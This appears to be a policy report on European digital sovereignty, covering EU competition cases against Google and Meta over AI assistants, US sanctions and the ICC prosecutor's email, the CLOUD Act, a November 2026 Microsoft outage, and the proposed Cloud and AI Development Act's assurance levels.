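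The two antitrust cases are based on Article 102, the EU treaty's ban on abusing a dominant position. The Commission has also opened "specification proceedings" under the Digital Markets Act to set out in detail how a gatekeeper must carry out a duty it already has. These proceedings cannot lead to a fine, but the Commission can open a separate case if the gatekeeper ignores the result.

| Subject | Legal basis | Opened | Latest stage |
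|---|---|---|---|
| Google's use of publishers' and YouTube content for AI | Article 102 | 9 December 2025 | Investigation continues; French publishers submitted new evidence in October 2026 |
| Access to Android for rival AI assistants | Digital Markets Act, Article 6(7) | 27 January 2026 | Binding decision on 16 July 2026; Google has appealed |
| Sharing of Google's search data | Digital Markets Act, Article 6(11) | 27 January 2026 | Binding decision on 16 July 2026; Google has appealed |
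| WhatsApp's terms for AI providers | Article 102 | 4 December 2025 | Temporary order on 9 June 2026; investigation continues |

### Publishers' and YouTube content

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results, and its AI Mode answers questions like a chatbot. Both draw on publishers' articles. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025), the Commission suspects that Google uses this material without paying publishers fairly or letting them refuse. Publishers could block Google's crawler, but they would then disappear from its search results, which many depend on for readers.

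The Commission is also concerned about YouTube. Anyone who uploads a video must let Google use it for purposes that include AI training, and Google does not pay them for this, according to Law360's *Google Faces EU Antitrust Probe Over AI Content Practices*. YouTube's rules also prevent rival developers from training on the videos. If the Commission proves this, the harm would affect both creators and every developer that competes with Gemini.

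Google replied in December 2025 that the complaint behind the case could stifle innovation in a market more competitive than ever. It has since introduced an opt-out that lets publishers keep their content out of its AI search features. The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that the Commission asked publishers in a questionnaire whether they planned to use the opt-out and what commercial factors would influence their choice.

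If a single newspaper opts out of Google's summaries, Google can write the same summary from competing publishers' articles. The newspaper loses its link in the summary, and readers may still not scroll down to its article. Opting out works only if most publishers do it together, but each gains by staying in while the others leave. Payment would help publishers more than a right to refuse that few can realistically use.

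Five French publishers' associations complained to the Commission about Google in October, using evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The Commission can fine Google up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, but it has no deadline for deciding the case.

### Android and search data

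Gemini can respond to voice commands, use information about what a person is doing on the phone and carry out tasks in other apps. Rival assistants have had only limited access to these functions on Android, which runs on the devices of 60 per cent of EU users. The July decision requires Google to open them to rivals, so that someone could call up ChatGPT by voice and ask it to book a taxi. Users should see the changes from July 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

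Google argues that the decision weakens vital security protections. The concern has some basis, since an assistant that can read messages and act in other apps could do serious damage if a criminal tricked it. EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, similarly argues in *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) that EU regulation is making AI less secure. The Commission made concessions on this point. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis on a competition law blog, finds that the final decision restricts five functions to assistants that pass a certification process run by Google. The April draft had not given Google that discretion. Certification is sensible, but an independent body would be a better judge than Google, whose own assistant competes with those seeking certification.

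The second decision requires Google to share anonymised data on queries, rankings, clicks and views with other search engines and with AI chatbots that offer search. According to BTW Media, a technology news site, recipients may use the data only to improve their search services, and Google does not have to share its algorithms. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that recipients will get daily records for up to five years, at prices based on cost. Google must start sharing the data in January 2027.

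Google had wanted to remove over 90 per cent of distinct queries from the data to protect privacy, as Rijo's title indicates. Those are mostly the rare queries that smaller search engines lack, so removing them would have made the data far less useful. But rare queries can also reveal who typed them. In 2006 the internet company AOL published 20 million searches with the users' names replaced by numbers, and journalists soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. The Commission's answer is to anonymise the data in several stages and let Google check each recipient for security and privacy risks before sharing anything.

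Google appealed against both decisions in September 2026, but appealing does not by itself postpone the deadlines. Google objects that the anonymisation is insufficient (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

As in cloud computing, European companies may not benefit most. Ecosia in Germany and Qwant in France can use the search data, but so can OpenAI, which has far more money to spend on it. Access to Android likewise helps all of Gemini's rivals, and the best known of them is American.

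### WhatsApp

Companies connect their own systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API. An airline can use this programming interface to answer passengers' questions, and until 2025 an AI company could use it to offer a general assistant inside WhatsApp. OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban such assistants, which left Meta AI as the only one on WhatsApp.

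Italy's competition authority was the first to order Meta to suspend the ban. The Commission sent Meta formal charges in February 2026. In March, Meta let rivals back in for a fee, but the Commission concluded that the fee had much the same effect as the ban. At a hypothetical 5 cents a message, a user who received 20 replies a day would cost the AI company €30 a month, while most people use assistants for free.

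On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban. It had used this emergency power only once before under the present rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the power requires both an apparent breach of competition law and an urgent risk of serious harm that a later decision could not repair. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or June 2029 at the latest.

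Meta argued that AI companies do not need WhatsApp to reach users, that chatbots strain its systems and that its fee had restored access. The Commission rejected all three arguments in the full decision, published in October, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. A 2025 ruling by the EU's top court had weakened the first argument. A dominant company traditionally had to share its infrastructure only if rivals could not do without it, but the court ruled in a case about Android Auto, Google's software for cars, that this test does not apply to a platform that its owner built for others to use. Meta built the WhatsApp interface for other companies and had already let AI providers use it.

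According to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026), Meta also complains that the order lets OpenAI use for free a product that many European companies pay for. This is only partly convincing, because under Meta's ordinary terms companies pay to send messages such as advertisements but not to reply to customers, and a chatbot mostly replies. But a popular chatbot could send far more replies than an airline does, and Meta has to carry them. A cost-based fee, like the one for Google's search data, would be a fairer permanent solution than free access.

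Meta said it would appeal. Meanwhile, the order preserves competition while people are still choosing an assistant, which a fine several years later could not do.

### AI assistants and the 2026 review

WhatsApp is already a designated service under the Digital Markets Act, but the Commission had to use Article 102 because, according to the law firm Steptoe, none of the Act's duties fitted the case. The duty to open WhatsApp, for example, covers rival messaging services but not AI assistants.

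Many respondents to the Commission's 2026 review of the Act wanted it to cover AI fully, with stronger duties where necessary. They raised problems such as unequal access to operating systems, favourable treatment of a gatekeeper's own AI and a lack of data for rivals. Some gatekeepers instead argued that the EU should abolish the Act or change it substantially. In April the Commission concluded that the Act was fit for purpose and needed no amendment.

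The Act therefore covers AI assistants only in some cases. According to the European Commission's *DMA Review*, the Act already covers AI that is part of a designated service, but the Commission would first have to designate a separate AI service. AI Overviews appear to be covered because they are part of Google Search. Even so, the Commission left them out of its July 2026 finding that Google Search favours Google's own services (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

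ChatGPT and the separate Gemini app fall into the second group. The Act has no category for AI assistants, but it has one for "virtual assistants", which lawmakers wrote with products such as Apple's Siri in mind. The Commission has said it will assess whether some AI services fit this category, but it had designated none by the time of the review. ICLE, an American think tank, notes that legal scholars disagree about whether a broad reading of the existing categories is enough or the EU must change the law.

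If the Commission designated Gemini as a virtual assistant, Google would have to show its users a list of competing assistants and let them choose one. Similar choice screens for browsers and search engines have brought smaller companies such as Ecosia and Qwant more users, but according to the trade publication PPC Land, Google still has more than 90 per cent of the EU search market. A choice screen for assistants might have a larger effect, because many people have not yet settled on an assistant.

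## Two interruptions of service: the International Criminal Court and the Microsoft outage of November 2026

Competition rules make it easier to change supplier, but they do not prevent interruptions of service. Two such interruptions have worried European governments. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft e-mail account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. In November 2026 a software defect cut off Microsoft's e-mail service around the world for almost a day. Moving to a European supplier would protect much better against sanctions than against software defects.

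### The prosecutor's e-mail

In November 2024 the Court, which sits in The Hague, issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. President Trump responded on 6 February 2025 by ordering sanctions on the prosecutor, Karim Khan. Under the order, anyone who gives him "financial, material, or technological support" risks fines and prison.

Court staff said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's e-mail address, according to *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025), an Associated Press report. He moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. His British bank accounts were also frozen, and some human rights groups stopped working with the Court.

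In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft (2025) said it had never suspended its services to the Court itself and had been in touch with the Court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official". heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial but would not explain how Khan had lost access, and that the Court declined to comment.

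In February 2026, Microsoft executive Hugh Milward went further and told British MPs that the Court had decided to cut Khan off, as the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records. One MP objected that Khan had no reason to give up his own account. Microsoft has since apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary on a news aggregator. Microsoft still maintains that the Court decides who among its users has access.

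In all these accounts, the American sanctions led to Khan losing his e-mail at the Court in The Hague. They differ only on who disconnected him. Both sides could be partly right if the Court's administrators closed his e-mail account because Microsoft had told them it could not lawfully serve him.

heise online reports that Microsoft's lawyers have since concluded that the company only provides a technical platform, so customers must decide which employees may use it. If the US Treasury accepts this view, Microsoft can obey sanctions without closing accounts, and the legal risk shifts to the customer.

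In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package. The Court confirmed the plan, according to Digital Watch's *ICC to replace Microsoft Office with European open-source platform*. According to Brussels Signal's *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office ‘to remain autonomous’* (2025), the supplier is ZenDiS, which the German state founded in 2022 and fully owns.

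New software solves only part of the Court's problem. The United States sanctioned four of the Court's judges in June 2025 and had sanctioned eleven judges and prosecutors by the end of the year. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, told Le Monde that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts.

### How American sanctions reach Europe

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury then adds the sanctioned person's name to a public list, and every "US person" must immediately freeze that person's property and stop providing them with money, goods or services. No judge has to approve the listing first.

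The term "US person" covers American companies and their foreign branches, so the rules apply whether a customer's data is in Virginia or Amsterdam. A subsidiary incorporated in Ireland usually falls outside the definition. But it depends on its American parent's software and engineers, and the United States can punish a foreign company that causes an American one to break the rules. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. The order against the Court also allows sanctions on foreigners who give a listed person material support, so even a European supplier faces some risk.

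The Treasury can license exceptions, and people affected can sue. Court staff and consultants in the United States had three lawsuits pending by May 2025, arguing that the sanctions violated their freedom of expression. One of them, the prosecution lawyer Eric Iverson, won temporary protection from prosecution. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing the order against two American human rights advocates. These rulings protect only the people who sued, and a European organisation without American constitutional rights would have a much weaker case.

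Europe's own countermeasure is the blocking statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids EU companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. The Commission did not extend it to the sanctions on the Court in 2025, although members of the European Parliament asked it to. Extending it would have helped against European banks that comply out of caution, but it would have left Microsoft's Irish subsidiary subject to two contradictory laws.

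### The CLOUD Act

Sanctions can stop a service but do not give the American government any data, which it can obtain separately under the CLOUD Act of 2018. The act grew out of a case in which Microsoft refused to hand over e-mails stored in Dublin. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, and Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court.

To read a customer's messages or files, American investigators must normally convince a judge that the material is likely to contain evidence of a crime. If the judge issues a warrant, the provider must hand over the data it covers that is in the provider's "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. The provider can ask the court to cancel the warrant, and the Act gives it a specific ground for doing so if disclosure would break the law of a country that has signed an agreement with the United States, as Britain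 and Australia have. The EU began negotiating such an agreement in 2019. Without one, American judges can still weigh European law against the needs of the investigation but do not have to defer to it.

European data protection law restricts transfers of personal data to foreign authorities when no international agreement covers them. A provider may therefore have to break either American or European law, and the American penalty usually comes first.

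There is little evidence that American authorities have used these powers against European organisations. Amazon says that since 2020, when it began publishing the figure, no request has led it to give the American government content that a business or government customer stored outside the United States. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he said this had not happened. Outsiders cannot check these statements, because American courts can forbid a provider to tell its customer about a warrant. American intelligence agencies also collect foreigners' communications under a separate law that does not require a warrant for each target.

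### The November 2026 outage

The outage began in the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service. In July 2026 Microsoft had installed a Windows update made only for these servers, and it contained a defect that could make parts of the system wait for one another until the server froze. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they ran mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was less severe (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

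The defect did no harm for over three months, until three conditions coincided on 12 November. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to the same gateway, American users were at their busiest, and nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was out of service. Microsoft first blamed an unrelated fault for the missing capacity, but its final report, *Post Incident Report* (2026), attributes it to planned maintenance.

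With 14 per cent of capacity missing, the remaining servers carried about 1.16 times their usual load, which Microsoft considers normal. But whenever a server froze, an automatic system sent its traffic to those still working, which then froze too. In under two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers had stopped responding. With only a fifth left, each would face five times its usual load. The barriers meant to contain a failure within one region did not work.

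Recovery was slow because Microsoft's usual tools for undoing changes could not quickly reverse one that was months old, and because waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it restarted. The times below come from Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, which summarise Microsoft's preliminary and final reports.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
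|---|---|
| 12 November, 16:20 | The outage begins |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers start installing a fix |
| 13 November, 14:17 | Webmail works again worldwide |
| 13 November, 16:10 | Microsoft records the end of the disruption, after 23 hours 50 minutes |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Some customers recovered sooner. Redmond (2026) reports in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that the interruption at his own organisation lasted nearly 18 hours. Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and Copilot also had problems, though Teams chats and meetings kept working for most people. Customers who use Copilot therefore risk losing their AI assistant and their e-mail at the same time.

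The effects are best documented in Britain, where almost every National Health Service trust lost e-mail. *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026) reports that hospitals cancelled some operations, including caesareans, that courts postponed cases and that police could not receive crime reports online. The minister responsible told Parliament that emergency departments had stayed open, but admitted that a longer outage could have been more serious.

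The outage also coincided with the EU leaders' first summit on AI, in Dublin. President Macron wrote afterwards that Europe's independence "cannot be outsourced", according to Stan's *Microsoft outage revives Europe's sovereignty push* (2026).

### Why a European supplier is not enough

The defect was unrelated to Microsoft being American. A European company that ran e-mail for most of a continent could make the same mistake, and it might have fewer engineers to repair it. In March 2021 a fire at the Strasbourg site of OVHcloud, France's largest cloud company, destroyed a data centre and took millions of websites offline. Some customers lost their data permanently because they had no copy elsewhere.

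Spreading customers over several suppliers limits the damage from any one failure. Suppose 100 hospitals use one e-mail supplier that has a 10 per cent chance of a day-long failure each year. If half of them move to a second, independent supplier with the same failure rate, the chance that at least one supplier fails during the year rises to 1 – 0.9², or 19 per cent. The average hospital still loses e-mail as often. But each supplier's failure now affects only 50 hospitals, and the other 50 can take urgent patients or pass on messages. To have fewer interruptions, a hospital also needs a backup from another supplier and staff who have practised using it.

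Splitting customers among suppliers limits the damage from an outage only if the suppliers do not fail together. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* reports that AWS and Azure had major outages about a week apart in October 2025. A company able to run on either would have kept working. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, whichever cloud their owners used. Two European clouds that share a data centre or a critical piece of software could also fail together.

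A second American supplier would not have helped Khan, so a public body that keeps Microsoft for daily work should have a European backup. Taylor Gese of the Future of Technology Institute, a European think tank, told Breese that leaving Microsoft and Amazon at once would be impossible and recommended adding at least a couple more providers for critical infrastructure.

### What the hyperscalers offer

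American cloud companies have responded with services designed to reassure European customers. The Commission's proposed cloud law would rank such services by how sovereign they are.

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026. The cloud is separate from Amazon's other data centres, and German companies run it with staff who live in the EU. Amazon says the cloud could keep operating if it lost all contact with the rest of the world. This protects it well against a failure elsewhere in AWS. But Amazon still owns the German companies, so an American court could well find that Amazon controls their data.

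Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to "suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe", Fortune reports. It has also promised European oversight of its European data centres and a backup copy of its code in Switzerland. A lawsuit would not delay an order unless a judge suspended the order. The promise would probably not have covered Khan either, since Microsoft says it never suspended its services to the Court. Azure Local, which runs on the customer's premises, offers more practical protection. Milward told MPs that it can run disconnected for a time, but only for some kinds of work.

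Customers can also encrypt their data and keep the keys, so that a provider served with a warrant can hand over only unreadable files. This works well for archives but less well for AI, because a model normally has to process readable text.

The third approach puts a European company in charge of American technology. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which offers Microsoft's services in France. Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud runs Microsoft's technology for German public bodies.

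| Offer | American demand for data | Sanctions or an order to stop service | Failure in the provider's main cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Weak protection, since Amazon owns it | Partial: built to run alone, but under an American owner | Good, unless both clouds have the same defect |
| Microsoft's legal promises | Weak: Microsoft can contest a demand but may lose | Weak: depends on winning in court | None |
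| Azure Local | Good if Microsoft has no access to the data | Partial: runs disconnected for a time | Good for work that runs locally |
| European-run ventures | Good, though their owners also do business in the United States | Partial: depends on American updates | Good, unless both clouds have the same defect |

The ventures' main weakness is that they depend on Microsoft and Google for updates. If the US government barred either company from supplying them, the venture affected could keep running the software it already had, but without security updates that software would become steadily more dangerous to use. Customers would have time to move, perhaps several months, if a suitable alternative existed.

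## Sovereign cloud: from Gaia-X to the Cloud and AI Development Act

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service built to limit foreign control over its data, operation or ownership. The hyperscalers' versions remain under American ownership, so European governments have spent seven years trying to write their own definition. Gaia-X, which began in 2019, set voluntary standards and had little effect on the market. An EU certification scheme then stalled because governments could not agree on whether to exclude foreign-owned providers. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the Council. The Act would require public bodies to use approved cloud services. It would also set stricter conditions for more sensitive work.

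### Gaia-X

Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, presented Gaia-X in October 2019, and France joined the next year. The founders planned to connect existing cloud companies through common rules and compatible interfaces, not to build a European AWS. A customer would be able to store data with one company, run software with another and leave either without much trouble. Many small cloud companies might then jointly offer services that none could provide alone.

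In 2021, 22 French and German companies and research bodies turned the project into an association based in Brussels. It grew to more than 300 members, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google as well as China's Alibaba and Huawei. Only members with headquarters in Europe could sit on the board, but the others could join the groups that drafted the rules. Admitting them made sense because a standard for moving data between clouds is of little use if the companies that hold most of the data ignore it. But those companies had the most to lose if customers could leave easily. Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, left in November 2021, arguing that the association was reinforcing the existing imbalance in the market.

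Gaia-X has produced rules on what providers must disclose, a set of labels and software that checks some of a provider's statements automatically, but not a European cloud that a hospital or ministry could buy. Companies have also used its ideas to build "data spaces", in which firms share data on agreed terms. The best known is Catena-X, through which carmakers and their suppliers exchange information about parts.

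Gaia-X also did not visibly reverse the fall in European providers' share of the cloud market, though much of that fall came before it had published any rules. Linking clouds adds capacity but no new products, so a customer who needs a managed database gains nothing from combining ten companies that sell only servers and storage. The labels were voluntary, and governments did not promise to buy only labelled services, so earning a label brought a provider few customers.

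Gaia-X now supports a legally binding approach. In a statement reproduced in Daily Squib's *Gaia-X Welcomes the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the association calls the Commission's proposal an important step.

### The certification deadlock

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 lets the Commission adopt security certificates that are valid in every member state. The Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to design one for cloud services, and ENISA published a first draft in December 2020. The draft had three levels (basic, substantial and high) and covered technical matters such as encryption and access controls.

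France wanted the highest level to cover ownership as well, as its own SecNumCloud certificate does. Since 2022, SecNumCloud has excluded providers in which one non-European shareholder owns more than 24 per cent, or all such shareholders together own more than 39 per cent. Later drafts of the EU scheme included similar conditions. Italy and Spain sided with France. The Netherlands, Ireland and several northern and eastern countries objected that a security certificate should test only security, and that a well-run American cloud may be safer against hackers than a small European one. France replied that access controls do not protect data if a foreign court can order the provider's parent company to hand it over. Both arguments are sound, because they concern different risks.

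In March 2024 a new draft dropped the ownership conditions and asked providers only to disclose where they keep data and which laws apply to them. Airbus, Orange, OVHcloud and other companies protested in an open letter. The EU has still not adopted any version.

The Commission now wants the certificate to cover technical security and the new Act to cover foreign control, after which work on the certificate would resume. This division may break the deadlock, since a government that opposes ownership rules would no longer have to block a useful security test. But the dispute continues over the Act, which borrows heavily from the French side. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, a law firm's analysis, finds that the proposal scales up ideas that member states have already tested, notably SecNumCloud.

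### The Commission's own contracts

In October 2025, before proposing the Act, the Commission tested a definition of sovereignty in its own procurement. It invited bids to supply EU institutions with sovereign cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years, and scored bidders on eight criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% | Where do the hardware and software come from? |
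| Strategic | 15% | Who owns and finances the provider? |
| Operational | 15% | Could European staff run the service alone? |
| Technology | 15% | Is the software open, and does it work with other products? |
| Legal | 10% | Can foreign law reach the provider? |
| Data and AI | 10% | Who controls the data and the AI models? |
| Security | 10% | Does the provider hold European certificates? |
| Environmental | 5% | How much energy does the service need? |

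The overall score is the sum of w × s/m over all eight criteria, where w is the criterion's weight, s the bidder's points on it and m the maximum points. A bidder with no points for legal independence and full marks on everything else would score 90 out of 100, although a foreign court could still demand its customers' data. The Commission therefore also set a minimum level for each criterion, so that strengths elsewhere could not make up for a serious weakness.

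It chose four suppliers in April 2026:

- Post Telecom of Luxembourg, working with the French companies OVHcloud and Clever Cloud
- STACKIT, which belongs to the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets
- Scaleway, the company that had left Gaia-X
- Proximus of Belgium, working with Mistral, S3NS and Clarence

Both S3NS and Clarence, a Luxembourg venture, run Google's software. The Commission therefore accepted that a European company can offer a sovereign service on American technology.

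The €180 million for the contracts is a ceiling on spending, so it does not show what the institutions pay for a server or how that compares with AWS. The winning bidders met the Commission's criteria, but this does not prove that their services match Amazon's in range or reliability. At €30 million a year, the contracts are too small to change the market. The EU spends €264 billion a year on American proprietary IT products and services, according to an EU strategy quoted by Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington.

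### The four assurance levels

The Act would extend the idea to the whole public sector. It defines four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services, and a service must meet the conditions of a level and all those below it to qualify. The table summarises the conditions in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
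|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign control | Allowed if the provider is established in the EU | Allowed if the provider proves it has safeguards | Not allowed, except from recognised countries | Not allowed |
| Staff | May give support from abroad, with safeguards | In the EU; EU citizens if the buyer asks | EU citizens | EU citizens |
| Customer data | In the EU, unless the buyer asks otherwise | Same | Same | Sensitive data always in the EU |
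| Foreign software | No specific limit | Allowed, with checks and an exit plan | Same as level 2 | Not allowed if a foreign entity controls its development |
| Security certificate | None, but must meet current standards | "Substantial" | "Substantial" | "High" |
| Who checks | The provider itself | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |

Level 1 already requires a foreign-controlled provider to guarantee that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has required such reports since 2021, so Chinese-owned clouds would probably be excluded, while American-owned ones should qualify.

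At level 2, a foreign-controlled provider must show that neither its owner nor the owner's government can read customer data, interrupt the service or make the provider enforce foreign sanctions that European law does not recognise. The CLOUD Act and the American sanctions on the International Criminal Court exposed these risks. A provider that uses foreign software must block any remote feature that could disrupt the service, have the source code of security-relevant parts audited and keep a plan for replacing the software if the supplier fails or its government restricts it.

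The levels do not cover hardware. This is probably unavoidable, because excluding American accelerators would leave Europe with almost no AI computing. The rules do cover software, however, and an Nvidia accelerator needs Nvidia's drivers and usually CUDA. Read strictly, level 4 would therefore rule out AI services that run on Nvidia's chips, even though it allows the chips themselves. The Commission may not have intended this, and the Council and Parliament should clarify it.

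The rules also leave out AI models, because the definition of a cloud service covers the delivery of an AI system over the internet but not the system itself or its underlying model. A European cloud could therefore run an American or Chinese open-weight model and still qualify for level 4, if the software around it met the conditions.

### Recognised countries

The exception at level 3 lets the Commission recognise a country outside the EU, so that auditors may assess providers from that country. Among other conditions, the country must:

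- have an EU decision confirming that it protects personal data adequately;
- be unable to use its control over a provider to obtain data in ways that conflict with EU law;
- have no power to make a provider interrupt its service or enforce sanctions, unless European law also allows it;
- keep its own cloud market and public contracts open to European companies.

The United States clearly fails the third condition as long as the president can order sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The EU's data protection decision on the country also covers only companies that have joined a particular scheme. Britain, Japan and Switzerland, with which the Commission discussed its plans, are more likely candidates. But Britain also has sanctions laws, so even a close partner might qualify only if the Commission interprets the condition loosely.

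*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a report by the European think tank Open Future with the law professor Kristina Irion, objects to letting the Commission recognise countries after lawmakers have passed the Act. It recommends a public consultation and a published assessment of each condition. These would be useful safeguards, because the Commission will be negotiating on trade with some of the countries that ask for recognition.

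### Who decides what a public body may buy

Governments would first have to identify which public activities matter for "public order". They would look at the sectors that EU cybersecurity law covers, such as health, energy and water, and at defence, policing, justice and border control. For each activity they would weigh how sensitive the data is, what would happen if a foreign state obtained it, and what harm an interruption would cause. They would then assign the activity level 2, 3 or 4, while all other public activities would need only level 1.

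The first assessments would be due a year after the Act enters into force, and new ones every two years after that. The Commission would write the method and could change the level a government chose if it found that level inadequate. A body that had to change provider would have at most 12 months to move.

A provider seeking level 1 assesses itself and sends the evidence to the authority in the EU country where it has its main office. Small and medium-sized companies do not need that authority's approval. For higher levels, the provider hires an independent auditor, and the national authority reviews the auditor's report. Other countries then have 60 days to object, and the Commission settles any remaining dispute. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, but the provider can choose its auditor, which may favour lenient ones. Other countries' right to object is therefore important,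 especially because the large American companies have their European headquarters in only a few countries.

Buyers can depart from the required level in three cases: when no recognised service meets their needs, when a similar tender in the previous year attracted no suitable bids, or when compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The Act does not specify how much extra cost is disproportionate.

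### Three providers

The results below are readings of the proposed text. No auditor has applied it yet.

| Provider | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European subsidiary of a US hyperscaler | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
| European-run venture using US technology | Yes | Likely | Possible | No |
| European-owned cloud | Yes | Yes, if audited | Likely | Only with suitable software |

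Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has its data centres and staff in the EU, so it should easily reach level 1. Whether it reaches level 2 depends on how auditors read the requirement to show it has taken measures to "ensure" that foreign access and disruption are "prevented". If they read it literally, no company with an American parent could meet it, because the parent must obey American warrants and sanctions. A more lenient auditor might accept separate management, local copies of the software and encryption keys that only the customer holds.

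In its explanation of the Act, the Commission writes that the tailored services cloud companies have launched "do not address the core sovereignty issues", which supports the strict reading. But if the Commission meant to exclude these services from level 2, it could have banned foreign control there, as it did at level 3. Open Future concludes that level 2 leaves room for arrangements involving American hyperscalers, and that outcome is more likely unless lawmakers change the text.

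S3NS is a European-run venture that uses Google's technology. At level 3, auditors must decide whether Google controls the company in practice. They would look at shareholdings, vetoes and any commercial links that might give Google influence over strategic decisions. S3NS has such a link because it cannot operate for long without Google's updates, though that may not amount to control. It already holds the French SecNumCloud certificate, which suggests that it could pass. It would also need staff who are all EU citizens and a documented plan for replacing Google's software. S3NS could not meet level 4, because Google decides how that software develops.

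The European provider OVHcloud meets the Act's ownership condition at every level, but it has subsidiaries in Canada and the United States. From level 2, the Act requires a European parent to separate itself effectively from such subsidiaries. European ownership does not always protect a provider from foreign court orders. In 2025 an Ontario judge upheld an order requiring OVHcloud to give data stored outside Canada to Canadian police. STACKIT has less business abroad, so it faces this problem less.

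At level 4, even a European provider would have to avoid software that an American firm controls, including Microsoft's Windows and Broadcom's VMware, which many companies use to divide one server into several virtual ones. Open-source replacements exist for both. But the Act's definition of control includes the power to "materially influence" a program's development, and American companies pay many of the programmers who maintain Linux, the open-source operating system on which most clouds run. If this counted as influence, hardly any cloud would reach level 4. A sensible auditor would ask whether the European provider could keep maintaining the software if American companies stopped contributing.

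### European added value and open source

The Act would also favour European suppliers in tenders. Buyers of innovative cloud and AI services would have to consider how far a bid contributes to a European industry, for example through European software, research or hardware. The Commission suggests that this "Union added value" should count for at most 15 of 120 points.

A hypothetical tender shows how much that could matter. Suppose price earns up to 50 points, technical quality up to 55 and added value up to 15. The cheapest bidder gets all 50 points for price, and every other bidder gets 50 times the lowest price divided by its own price. A European company with 13 points for added value leads an American one with 4 by 9 points. If their technical scores are equal, the European company can charge about 22 per cent more and still tie. That could decide a close contest, even though the text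 requires that the criterion not be decisive. The lead would not help a company whose product lacks something the buyer needs.

This criterion is milder than the ownership conditions and probably does more for a home industry per euro spent, since it rewards companies for using European components without excluding their rivals. Foreign companies could also earn the points, and Inside Global Tech suggests the criterion might lead global companies to do more research and manufacturing in the EU. At first, hardware would rarely give any bidder an advantage, because nearly all of them use American accelerators.

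The Act's article on open source is titled "open source first", but the duty is weak. Governments must "encourage" public bodies to use open-source components, taking cost, security and other factors into account. A ministry that preferred a closed product would not have to explain its choice. Open Future wants a rule that actually puts open source first. This would reduce dependence on a single supplier, though public bodies would still need to pay somebody to maintain the software.

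Two other measures would let public bodies cooperate. The Commission could buy cloud services, software and AI systems on behalf of national and local authorities, which would help small authorities that lack expertise or bargaining power. Public bodies could also share spare computing capacity through a voluntary network called the EuroCloud Federation. They could charge each other no more than the cost of sharing, and private companies could not take part directly.

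### Data centres

The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity "in the next five-to-seven years" and reach the capacity Europe needs by 2035. If the period starts with the June 2026 proposal, capacity would have to grow by about 25 per cent a year to triple by 2031, or about 17 per cent a year to triple by 2033.

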